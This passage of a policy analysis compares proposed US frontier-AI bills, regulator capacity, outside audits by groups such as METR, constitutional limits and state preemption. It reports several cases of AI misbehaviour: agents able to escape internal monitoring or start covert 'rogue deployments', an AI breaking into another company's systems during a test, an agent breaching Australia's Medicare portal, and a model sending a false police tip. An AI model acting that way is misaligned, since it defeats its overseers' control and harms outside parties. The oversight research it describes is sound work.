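Anthropic's earlier proposals emphasized transparency. In July 2025 the company suggested requiring only the largest developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their tests. It suggested thresholds of roughly $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. FRONTIER's requirements for large developers are similar but add an annual audit.

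Dario Amodei's comparison with aviation implies a much stronger regulator. An aircraft maker has to satisfy the FAA before its plane carries passengers, and the FAA can withhold approval without proving that the plane would crash. Of the current bills, MONITOR comes closest to that rule. SAFE is also similar to the rule, because it would require models to meet government standards.

The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the fall was much weaker. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. By comparison, the FAA can keep an unapproved airliner on the ground without going to court.

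In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. In June, the Commerce Department had needed only a letter to get Fable off the market. Hashim also worried that passing a weak law would use up Congress's interest in the subject and delay a stronger law.

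Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part, but it did not address the criticism of the court requirement. Anthropic had a good reason to want protection from arbitrary orders, because it had just been subject to one, and a judge's approval is a familiar safeguard. But FRONTIER would provide much of that protection by letting the government act first and requiring it to justify the order quickly afterward.

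### An invented model under three bills

Suppose a company called Larkspur has earned $7 billion over three years and spent $12 billion on AI development. It trains a model called Heron with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, then uses another 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> to improve it. The total is 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so Heron is a frontier model under the July FRONTIER text, and Larkspur is in the top tier. Assume that SAFE and MONITOR cover Heron too, and that all three laws are fully in force.

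Under FRONTIER, Larkspur does not need permission to train Heron, but it must already have registered, published a safety framework and hired a licensed verifier. When its engineers start using Heron to write code for the next model, Larkspur includes the risks in its quarterly summary to the Under Secretary.

On September 1 the verifier reports that Heron could help an amateur attack a power grid, and recommends stricter monitoring of users. Larkspur disagrees and has until September 15 to explain why, and the verifier has up to a week after that to give an opinion. But Larkspur can legally release Heron on September 2, as long as it publishes the required report on the model and does not hide the results of its own risk assessment. If the verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order Larkspur to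 stop.

Under SAFE, government evaluators test Heron before Larkspur's engineers can use it in their work. If Heron fails a federal standard on cyberattacks, Larkspur has to fix the problem, even if it disagrees with the evaluators. CAISI may also have limited how much of the next model's development Heron can do, in which case Larkspur has to keep people in charge of the research. Larkspur can release Heron to the public only after it meets the standards, and the Secretary can still block the release.

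Under MONITOR, a private verifier assesses Heron and the regulator decides whether to approve it. Larkspur's disagreement with the verifier would now be part of the application. Larkspur would have to persuade the regulator that Heron was safe enough, and its customers would have to wait until the regulator decided.

FRONTIER would burden Larkspur the least if the verifier was wrong about the power grid, but if the verifier was right, the public would be relying on the Secretary to recognize an imminent danger before someone used Heron in an attack. SAFE and MONITOR would stop more dangerous models before release, but they would also delay some harmless ones.

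### If the president signed a bill on March 1, 2027

Most of SAFE would take effect on September 1, 2028, 18 months after it became law, but the emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately. If Larkspur finished Heron in June 2027, it could use and sell the model for more than a year before the federal standards applied, and it might have replaced Heron by then. Eighteen months before December 2026, Lutnick had just given CAISI its current name, and neither Fable nor GPT-5.6 existed.

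Hashim and colleagues call the delay SAFE's biggest problem, but FRONTIER's strictest duty could take about as long to take effect. Under the July text, the Under Secretary would have until August 28, 2027, to write the rules for licensing verifiers. Frameworks, audits and registration would be due by March 1, 2028. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the first suitable one is licensed. Even if that license were issued on the day the rules were due, Larkspur could wait until August 28, 2028, four days before SAFE's main measures would begin. The verifier's first report might not arrive until early 2029. The emergency power and the duty to publish a report on each new model have no such delay.

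Some delay is unavoidable, because a new regulator has to hire people and consult the public before it can enforce standards. But incident reports, access for government testers and protection of model weights against theft do not need a complete set of safety standards. Congress could require those within a few months and keep the longer deadline for the rest.

The 18 months would also split the work between two administrations. Trump's Commerce Department would write most of the SAFE standards, which would take effect about two months before the 2028 presidential election. The department would have less than five months to enforce them before the next president took office.

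## Could a regulator check what AI companies tell it?

FRONTIER and SAFE would both let the Commerce Secretary stop a dangerous model, but the Secretary would first have to find out that it was dangerous. The developer is almost always in a better position to know, because it holds the model, runs most of the tests and decides which results to report. It also sees what its staff do with models that nobody outside the company has used.

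Federal agencies can lack access to a model even after a company announces it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. Before an announcement, the government may know nothing. Rep. Whitesides's office complains that no federal agency had "advance visibility" when an AI system escaped an internal test last summer and broke into another company's systems.

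A company can mislead a regulator without lying, by running an easy test or leaving out a bad result. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends more reporting on models that companies use internally, but acknowledges that such reports may be hard to verify.

### Duties that depend on unbuilt tests

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines what it would take to carry out each provision of OpenAI's June blueprint. Many of the blueprint's duties depend on things nobody has built. For example, developers would have to evaluate their models for progress toward recursive self-improvement, but researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Developers would also have to hire independent auditors, but very few qualified firms exist.

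Khan calls these "unstated prerequisites", which is a little harsh, because OpenAI's blueprint proposes building up CAISI first and making its evaluations mandatory only once it has enough expertise and capacity. But the blueprint gives no test for when CAISI has reached that point, so a reluctant Congress or administration could delay the mandatory evaluations indefinitely.

The blueprint also leaves some key terms undefined, including "severe risk", on which its evaluations, whistleblower protections and liability rules all depend. An engineer who wanted to report a dangerous model could not be sure that the law would protect her job. Congress had a similar problem with its 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Khan notes that four years later, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. The July FRONTIER text is better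 because it defines catastrophic risk in deaths and dollars, although someone still has to judge whether a particular model creates that risk.

Under the blueprint, a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline for its pre-release review, so the review would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should instead give CAISI a limited extension.

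CAISI would also develop its tests with the companies it was testing. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their help, because most of the expertise is inside the companies, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say. These safeguards matter because whoever designs a test of self-improvement strongly influences what counts as dangerous.

### How much access does a checker need?

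Developers resist giving outsiders deep access to their models because it could expose trade secrets or private data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much that access helps auditors. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied each probe's size, the number of queries it could make and its access to the model's internal calculations.

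How much internal access helped depended on the task. In one experiment, the probes estimated whether simple classifiers favored one group of people over another, and extra queries and larger probes helped more than access to the classifiers' internals. In another, internal access was decisive for detecting a developer who passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. In the last experiment, the probes tested for lies by four large language models. Access to one layer of a model's internal calculations helped a great deal, but access to more layers added little.

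The classifiers were tiny, the language models were well behind the frontier, and the researchers knew the right answers when they trained the probes, an advantage a real auditor would not have. Still, the results suggest that a law promising auditors "access" should also guarantee them enough queries, computing power and time, and let them see inside a model when they have reason to suspect cheating.

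### Three ways to check

| | Government evaluators | Licensed private verifiers | Audits of a company's own promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Can use classified information; need a legal right to see models and records | Can test models if the law or the company allows it | Mostly company records and interviews |
| Independence | Take no fees from developers, but face political pressure | Depend on developers for work unless someone else assigns it | The developer writes the standard and usually chooses the auditor |
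| Who pays? | Taxpayers, unless Congress charges fees | Developers | Developers |
| Speed | Depends on hiring and budget | Could expand quickly, but few firms are qualified | Quickest to start, because the promises already exist |

A regulator could combine these methods. For example, a government evaluator could test the riskiest models while a private auditor checked whether the company kept its computers secure.

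### Government evaluators and CAISI's budget

The federal government already relies on private firms to assess the security of cloud computing services, because there are too many products for it to check itself. Khan argues that this reason hardly applies to frontier AI developers, because there are few of them. Government evaluators could also test models against classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. That advantage is mostly potential so far, because the clearances and data-sharing arrangements they would need do not exist in usable form.

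CAISI has some strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. But its British counterpart has more than three times as many people, according to Transformer. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI's current funding would pay for about 43 of them if it spent the money on nothing else.

| Annual amount | What it is |
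|---|---|
| $15 million | CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026, including half of a two-year loan |
| $20 million | Authorization in the bill the House Science Committee approved |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited center that runs basic evaluations |
| $28 million | The administration's request for fiscal year 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a fully equipped center |
| $100 million | Authorization in the Great American AI Act draft |

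The administration requested more funding for CAISI than the House committee's bill would authorize. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the request would raise CAISI's base budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programs as a whole. In January, White House science director Michael Kratsios told Representative Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

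IFP's estimate of $84 million may be too low for the regulator in the SAFE Act. IFP based it on the tasks in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which did not include approving every new frontier model or placing evaluators inside companies. More computing power would not solve the problem. IFP expects computing to be a small part of the budget, and Khan thinks the main constraints are competing with industry salaries and setting up classified computer systems.

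More money would not make CAISI independent of the White House. In April the administration removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job, and Transformer attributed this partly to hostility toward Anthropic. His successor left within months. In November, two former government officials told ABC News that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Closer ties could also make it harder for staff to tell the White House that a favored company's model was unsafe.

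### Who should choose the private verifier?

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as people who audit systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". An evaluator who expects to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, as Enron's auditor did. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this incentive with that of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get a top rating for its mortgage securities from one agency could take them to another.

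Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose a qualified verifier for each job and pay it from the fund. If a company refused to hand over information, a neutral arbitrator would decide whether it had to. A verifier could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding records. Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations in the evaluation field and want verifiers to cover many more uses of AI, which would also enlarge their market. But the fund does not depend on that expansion, and it would reduce a developer's control over its verifier.

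The fund would not create more experts. Evaluators and company staff often belong to the same professional and social circles, and Kalkar and colleagues worry that the two groups will share blind spots. They suggest testing evaluators by mixing cases with known answers into their ordinary work, without telling them which cases are tests. Forensic laboratories test their staff in a similar way.

### What METR found inside the companies

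The best evidence about outside review comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In February and March 2026, it studied the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR use their most capable internal models and see unpublished information, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without any human knowing.

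METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is useful because readers can otherwise only guess whether a redacted passage matters.

METR has criticized the companies that cooperate with it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the report's public version. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared another unpublished document, which included an internal review of the report and some of Anthropic's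 monitoring results.

Another review, published in October as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, examined how OpenAI monitors the agents it uses internally. Two researchers, from METR and the safety organization Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system with deep access. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs for its most capable models.

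The public saw much less of METR's next review. In its November *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers speed up. The concern is plausible, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgment. A regulator with a legal right to the full evidence could check that judgment without publishing the details.

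An outside review can also be too narrow to answer the obvious questions. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. The three could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't public.

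These reviews show that a few skilled people can find serious problems in weeks, even without a statute. But a company that disliked the findings could refuse the next review. METR also discloses that AI companies give it access to their models and tokens, the units by which they meter usage. Much of its work would be harder if they stopped.

### Audits of a company's own promises

An auditor can check whether a developer follows its own safety framework without knowing how to measure every dangerous ability. If the framework requires two executives to approve each release, the auditor can ask for their signatures. But a company with a weak framework can pass easily. Khan adds that such an audit would not show whether the company's public safety report was complete or its redactions were justified. Companies could file an unredacted copy with the regulator, who could compare it with the public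 version.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is the closest thing to a trial of this approach. It holds companies to the safety frameworks they publish. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law provided no systematic way to verify compliance, so officials would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of how California is carrying out the law (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), is more favorable. It describes SB 53 as a way for the government to gather evidence before deciding on stricter rules, and argues that the law empowers public bodies to check companies' claims. But it also concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The state still has to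 decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. ARI's criticism therefore still applies a year later. The law gives California more information and some promises to enforce, but it does not require an outside evaluation.

The Carnegie study also illustrates how small the pool of experts is. Since finishing their work on it, one contributor has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports. A member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These moves don't show that the study is biased, but a regulator that hires from the same pool will need strict conflict-of-interest rules.

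### Incidents reported months late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

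In July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Goyal and colleagues point out that even the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger the duty to report. The Medicare breach and the false tip probably wouldn't have either, since neither is known to have injured anyone or created a catastrophic risk.

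A federal law could require a short report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, including during a test. Regulators might then receive many reports of trivial events, so they could ask for a full investigation only in serious cases. A reporting deadline would achieve little if the company had not noticed the incident, so the law would also need to require developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs, so that a regulator could find out later what happened.

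### What would have to come first?

Congress could require incident reports and access for government testers before new safety tests are developed, though it would have to define a reportable incident precisely. Khan considers public safety reports and whistleblower protections the easiest duties to start, because existing laws and company documents provide templates.

CAISI has to be funded at about the same time, because hiring staff and getting them security clearances will take time after a bill is signed. Its staff could then develop tests on real models and publish the methods when that would not help attackers. Outside researchers would need to check that a test measures what it is supposed to before a company could fail a legal standard because of it.

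Private verifiers should be licensed for a kind of work only after tests for it exist. Kalkar and colleagues would license each verifier only for work it could show it was competent to do, and would tighten the requirements as methods improved. A firm might qualify to assess a developer's computer security years before anyone could qualify to measure recursive self-improvement.

Mandatory evaluations could then begin with the dangers CAISI can already test reasonably well, such as hacking. Waiting for reliable tests of every danger would leave the most capable models unchecked for too long. The emergency power to stop a model does not need to wait for any of this, because officials can use it on specific evidence, such as evidence that a model has just broken into a hospital's computers.

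## What limits would the Constitution and the courts set?

No American court has ruled on a law that requires approval for an AI model, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software counts as speech. Lawyers have to argue from other cases, such as those on encryption programs and film censors. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies such cases to licensing and concludes that Congress could require approval for frontier models if it drafted the law carefully. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosts the paper, calls it a starting point because the subject is outside its governance team's expertise.

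### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech". When a law burdens speech, the court's choice of legal test often decides the case.

| Test | What the government must show | Where courts use it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Laws that single out speech for its content |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law advances a substantial interest without restricting much more speech than necessary | Laws aimed at something other than content; most limits on advertising |
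| *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising | A required statement is factual, uncontroversial, related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome | Many disclosures that businesses must make |

In *Bernstein* (1999), a federal appeals court in California held that encryption source code was speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the government could not require a license to publish the code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it never became binding precedent. In *Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York agreed that code can be expressive but upheld a ban on sharing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

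The newest ruling is less favorable to programmers. New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents files for 3D-printing guns (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). The company Defense Distributed argued that all code is speech, but in February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled against it. The judges accepted that code can be speech but found that the company had not supplied enough facts to show that its files were expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). In August, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code.

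A language model includes both programs and weights. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the training programs, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which nobody can read. Paradis (2024) reaches nearly the opposite result in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He treats most programs as instructions, which the government can restrict fairly easily. He considers the weights "pure speech" because they encode human writing that the developer selected and arranged. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. He therefore argues that laws on the size or release of language models would face strict scrutiny.

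The law professors Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein object that no human writes the weights and that even specialists can barely interpret them. Paradis replies that nobody can read the etchings on a CD either, and that courts protect music although it has no literal meaning. His argument would be strong against a law that told developers which opinions to train into a model, but it is weaker against a law on hacking ability, which a CD does not have.

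Whether the First Amendment protects AI outputs is disputed too. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect them as the speech of the person using the model, partly because listeners have rights as well as speakers. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that states have only narrow room to regulate them, while the America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* questions whether chatbot conversations deserve protection. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

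Because so much is unsettled, drafters would be safer regulating what models can do and how companies behave than what models write. Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, says this is partly why he prefers to regulate frontier labs "as *entities*" rather than their models.

### When is an approval requirement unlawful?

A prior restraint is an order or rule that stops speech before anyone hears it, and courts presume it unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979 a judge in Wisconsin blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court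 ruled on it.

Courts can uphold a permit system if it limits officials' discretion. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove there that the law did not protect it. The Court has required less of permit systems unrelated to content, such as the one for large events in Chicago's parks, but even these need clear standards and a way to challenge decisions in court.

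The test a model has to pass would determine which line of cases applies. Measuring whether a model can break into a computer network looks like a test of conduct. Checking whether it will explain how to make a pathogen involves judging text, and Mark and Scher accept that a court might apply strict scrutiny to that. They think the government could still win, because in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. The comparison is imperfect because that ban covered help to particular groups, while a model's release is open to everyone.

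An approval law would be easiest to defend in court if it published its criteria, set a short deadline and gave developers a fast appeal in which the government had to justify a refusal. The MONITOR Act would be vulnerable to challenge if it let the regulator delay a decision indefinitely. The government might also need stronger evidence to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights than to block a paid service, because posting weights for anyone to download is closer to publishing a book.

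### Required disclosures

Disclosure is the lightest duty in the American bills, but requiring a company to publish something also regulates its speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes how courts have become less willing to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to such laws. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, blocked a state law that made social media companies report on how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a requirement for online services to assess the risk of children seeing harmful content, even though those assessments would have gone to the state in confidence. A requirement for AI companies to report risks might therefore be blocked even if the reports were kept confidential.

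The first test for AI is xAI's challenge to a California law that requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal found that the law was probably constitutional, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He left it in force but applied intermediate scrutiny, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later. xAI appealed.

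Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product rather than judgments on contested questions. Legislators could follow that advice by requiring developers to publish test results and security incidents. Requiring an opinion on the chance of catastrophe would fit the advice less well, because scientists disagree about that chance, and the Ninth Circuit has struck down cancer warnings over similar scientific disagreement. Giving government testers access to a model would probably raise fewer speech problems, because the developer would be allowing an inspection rather than making a statement.

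### How specific must the statute be?

The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to an agency. When Congress lets an agency set rules, it must supply an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow, a phrase the Supreme Court introduced in 1928. 1935 is the only year in which the Court has struck down statutes for lacking one. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted six to three to uphold a telephone and internet subsidy program whose size the Federal Communications Commission sets. A duty to reduce defined catastrophic risks would very likely meet the test. The SAFE Act's power to limit the growth of AI capabilities would be easier to defend in court if Congress also stated what risk the limit was meant to prevent.

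The major questions doctrine is the greater danger for an AI regulator. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general phrase in the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity from coal to other sources. A decision that large needed "clear congressional authorization". Mark and Scher are certain that AI licensing is also large enough to need it, and they found no agency that already has the power to license AI. NIST's founding statute covers voluntary standards, so the Commerce Department could not turn CAISI into a licensing body by writing a rule. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to make developers report on their models, exists to secure supplies for national defense and contains little about restricting a product. Congress should therefore name each major power in the statute, including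 any power to stop the publication of weights.

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) affects smaller questions. For 40 years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but now they decide the meaning themselves. Suppose a developer trains a new model partly on answers from an older one, and the regulator counts the older model's computation toward the legal threshold. If the statute does not define "training", a judge will decide whether that computation counts, perhaps two years later, when the technique is no longer used.

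The ruling still lets Congress expressly authorize an agency to define a term, and a court will then check only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly. Judges also still tend to accept an agency's technical findings, such as that a model can disable a power grid. Because AI changes quickly, a statute should fix the purpose and the powers but explicitly let the agency update definitions and tests.

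Updating the rules could still be slow. Mark and Scher note that White House review can take 90 days for a proposed rule and another 90 for the final one, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. Getting approval to collect information from companies can take more than 200 days. The paper recommends exempting an AI regulator from both White House review and public comment.

A complete exemption from notice and comment goes too far. Comments expose mistakes, and an agency that has answered them can more easily show a court that its rule was not arbitrary. Congress could keep the full process for rules on which developers the law covers and how much risk is acceptable, and let the agency change its test methods immediately and take comments afterward. Agencies can already skip advance notice for good cause, and government auditors reported in 2012 that agencies had issued about a third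 of major rules without it.

### How much can private verifiers decide?

In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a system in which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve or change them, because the government had the final decision. The Court applied the same principle in *Consumers' Research* to a private company that helps run the subsidy program but only advises the Federal Communications Commission.

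The timing of government review also matters. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA, a private body that polices stockbrokers, probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

FRONTIER's verifiers should easily survive a constitutional challenge because they only make recommendations. A law that let a private verifier block a release by itself would be vulnerable to one. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's private regulators would need an agency to approve their rules before those rules bound anyone. The same requirement would apply to any private arbitrator with power to make companies hand over records. The safest arrangement is to treat a verifier's report as evidence and leave the decision to an official. That is only a legal minimum, because judges usually ask whether an agency could overrule the private body, but seldom ask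 whether the agency has enough staff to notice when it should do so.

### Can Congress protect regulators from the president?

From 1935, Congress could protect the members of some commissions by letting the president remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, because the agency writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the Court considers executive power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress can probably no longer protect commissioners at any agency with such powers. An AI licensing commission would have these powers, so the president could probably dismiss its members at will.

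The Court kept an exception for the Federal Reserve. In a separate decision that day, it found that the administration had failed to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, argue her case before Trump fired her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The exception rests on the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a commission created in 2027 would not have.

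Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a quorum (a minimum number of members for a decision), or a supermajority vote that needs support from both parties. The Congressional Research Service warns that these rules could leave an agency unable to act. A president who fired enough commissioners to break the quorum would halt every new release under a licensing law. If the commission had only emergency powers, the firings would leave nobody able to stop a dangerous model.

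*Slaughter* removes the main legal advantage of a commission, which strengthens the case for a single director, who can at least act quickly. Congress could limit political pressure on the director through procedure, for example by requiring the director to publish the technical staff's findings, with secrets removed, alongside each decision. The ruling does little to weaken the main AI bills, because they would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department, which already answers to the president.

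### Blocking a release fairly

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking anyone's property or liberty without due process of law. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, and the burden that extra safeguards would place on the government. Normally the government has to give notice and a hearing before it acts.

National security does not remove that duty. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond. An AI developer could expect at least as much in an ordinary case, and its claim would be stronger once its model was on sale. Mark and Scher recommend that the statute state exactly when a right to release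 begins and make licenses expire unless the developer renews them.

In an emergency, officials can act before holding a hearing, as the Supreme Court ruled in 1908 when it allowed Chicago to seize rotten poultry. But the hearing must follow soon. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Court accepted the immediate suspension but not the lack of a prompt hearing, since the suspension could end before anyone ruled on it. The July FRONTIER text has a similar weakness, because a developer that asked for a hearing on the first day of a 45-day order might wait until day 30 for a decision. A preliminary hearing within a week, before an official who had no part in the order, would make the power much easier to defend.

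Developers also need to know in advance what could get a model blocked. The Third Circuit upheld New Jersey's gun-file law against a vagueness challenge because the law named a type of file and what the file had to be able to do. An AI law could likewise list abilities, such as taking control of a power grid without human help. A standard such as "unacceptably dangerous" would give developers much less warning.

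The Constitution also forbids officials to treat one company worse than similar companies for no rational reason. In 2000 the Supreme Court let an Illinois homeowner sue her village on that ground after it demanded a 33-foot strip of her land in return for a water connection, when her neighbors had given up only 15 feet. Developers would rarely win such a case, according to Mark and Scher, but an official who blocks one model should record how its test results differed from those of models still on sale.

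## Should federal rules replace state AI laws?

Congress can override state AI laws by passing its own statute, which lawyers call preemption. California, New York and Illinois already have laws for frontier developers. Since spring 2025, members of Congress have argued over whether federal rules should replace such laws, add to them or leave them alone.

### What the three states require

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026, and it should take effect on the same day as New York's law, because Illinois bills that pass by the end of May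 normally take effect the following January 1.

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and put the heaviest duties on large developers, generally those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The laws also use the same single-incident definition of a catastrophe as the July FRONTIER text.

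| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | Mid-2026 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

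The Future of Privacy Forum is the source for the Illinois deadline, but CSIS lists it as 15 days. Illinois's audit requirement is the most important difference. Legislators in California and New York included outside evaluations in earlier versions of their bills but removed them after industry opposition.

### The 2025 moratorium

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but would have let them keep laws that made AI easier to develop or use.

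According to the most alarming reading, a critical analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the ban covered "nearly everything a modern computer can do" and would have spared no state law. Bullock thinks it would have spared laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, but agrees that Congress would have replaced the others with "essentially nothing".

Supporters offered to shorten the ban to five years, but the compromise collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Not all 99 senators opposed preemption. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the Senate effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it once it had no chance of passing.

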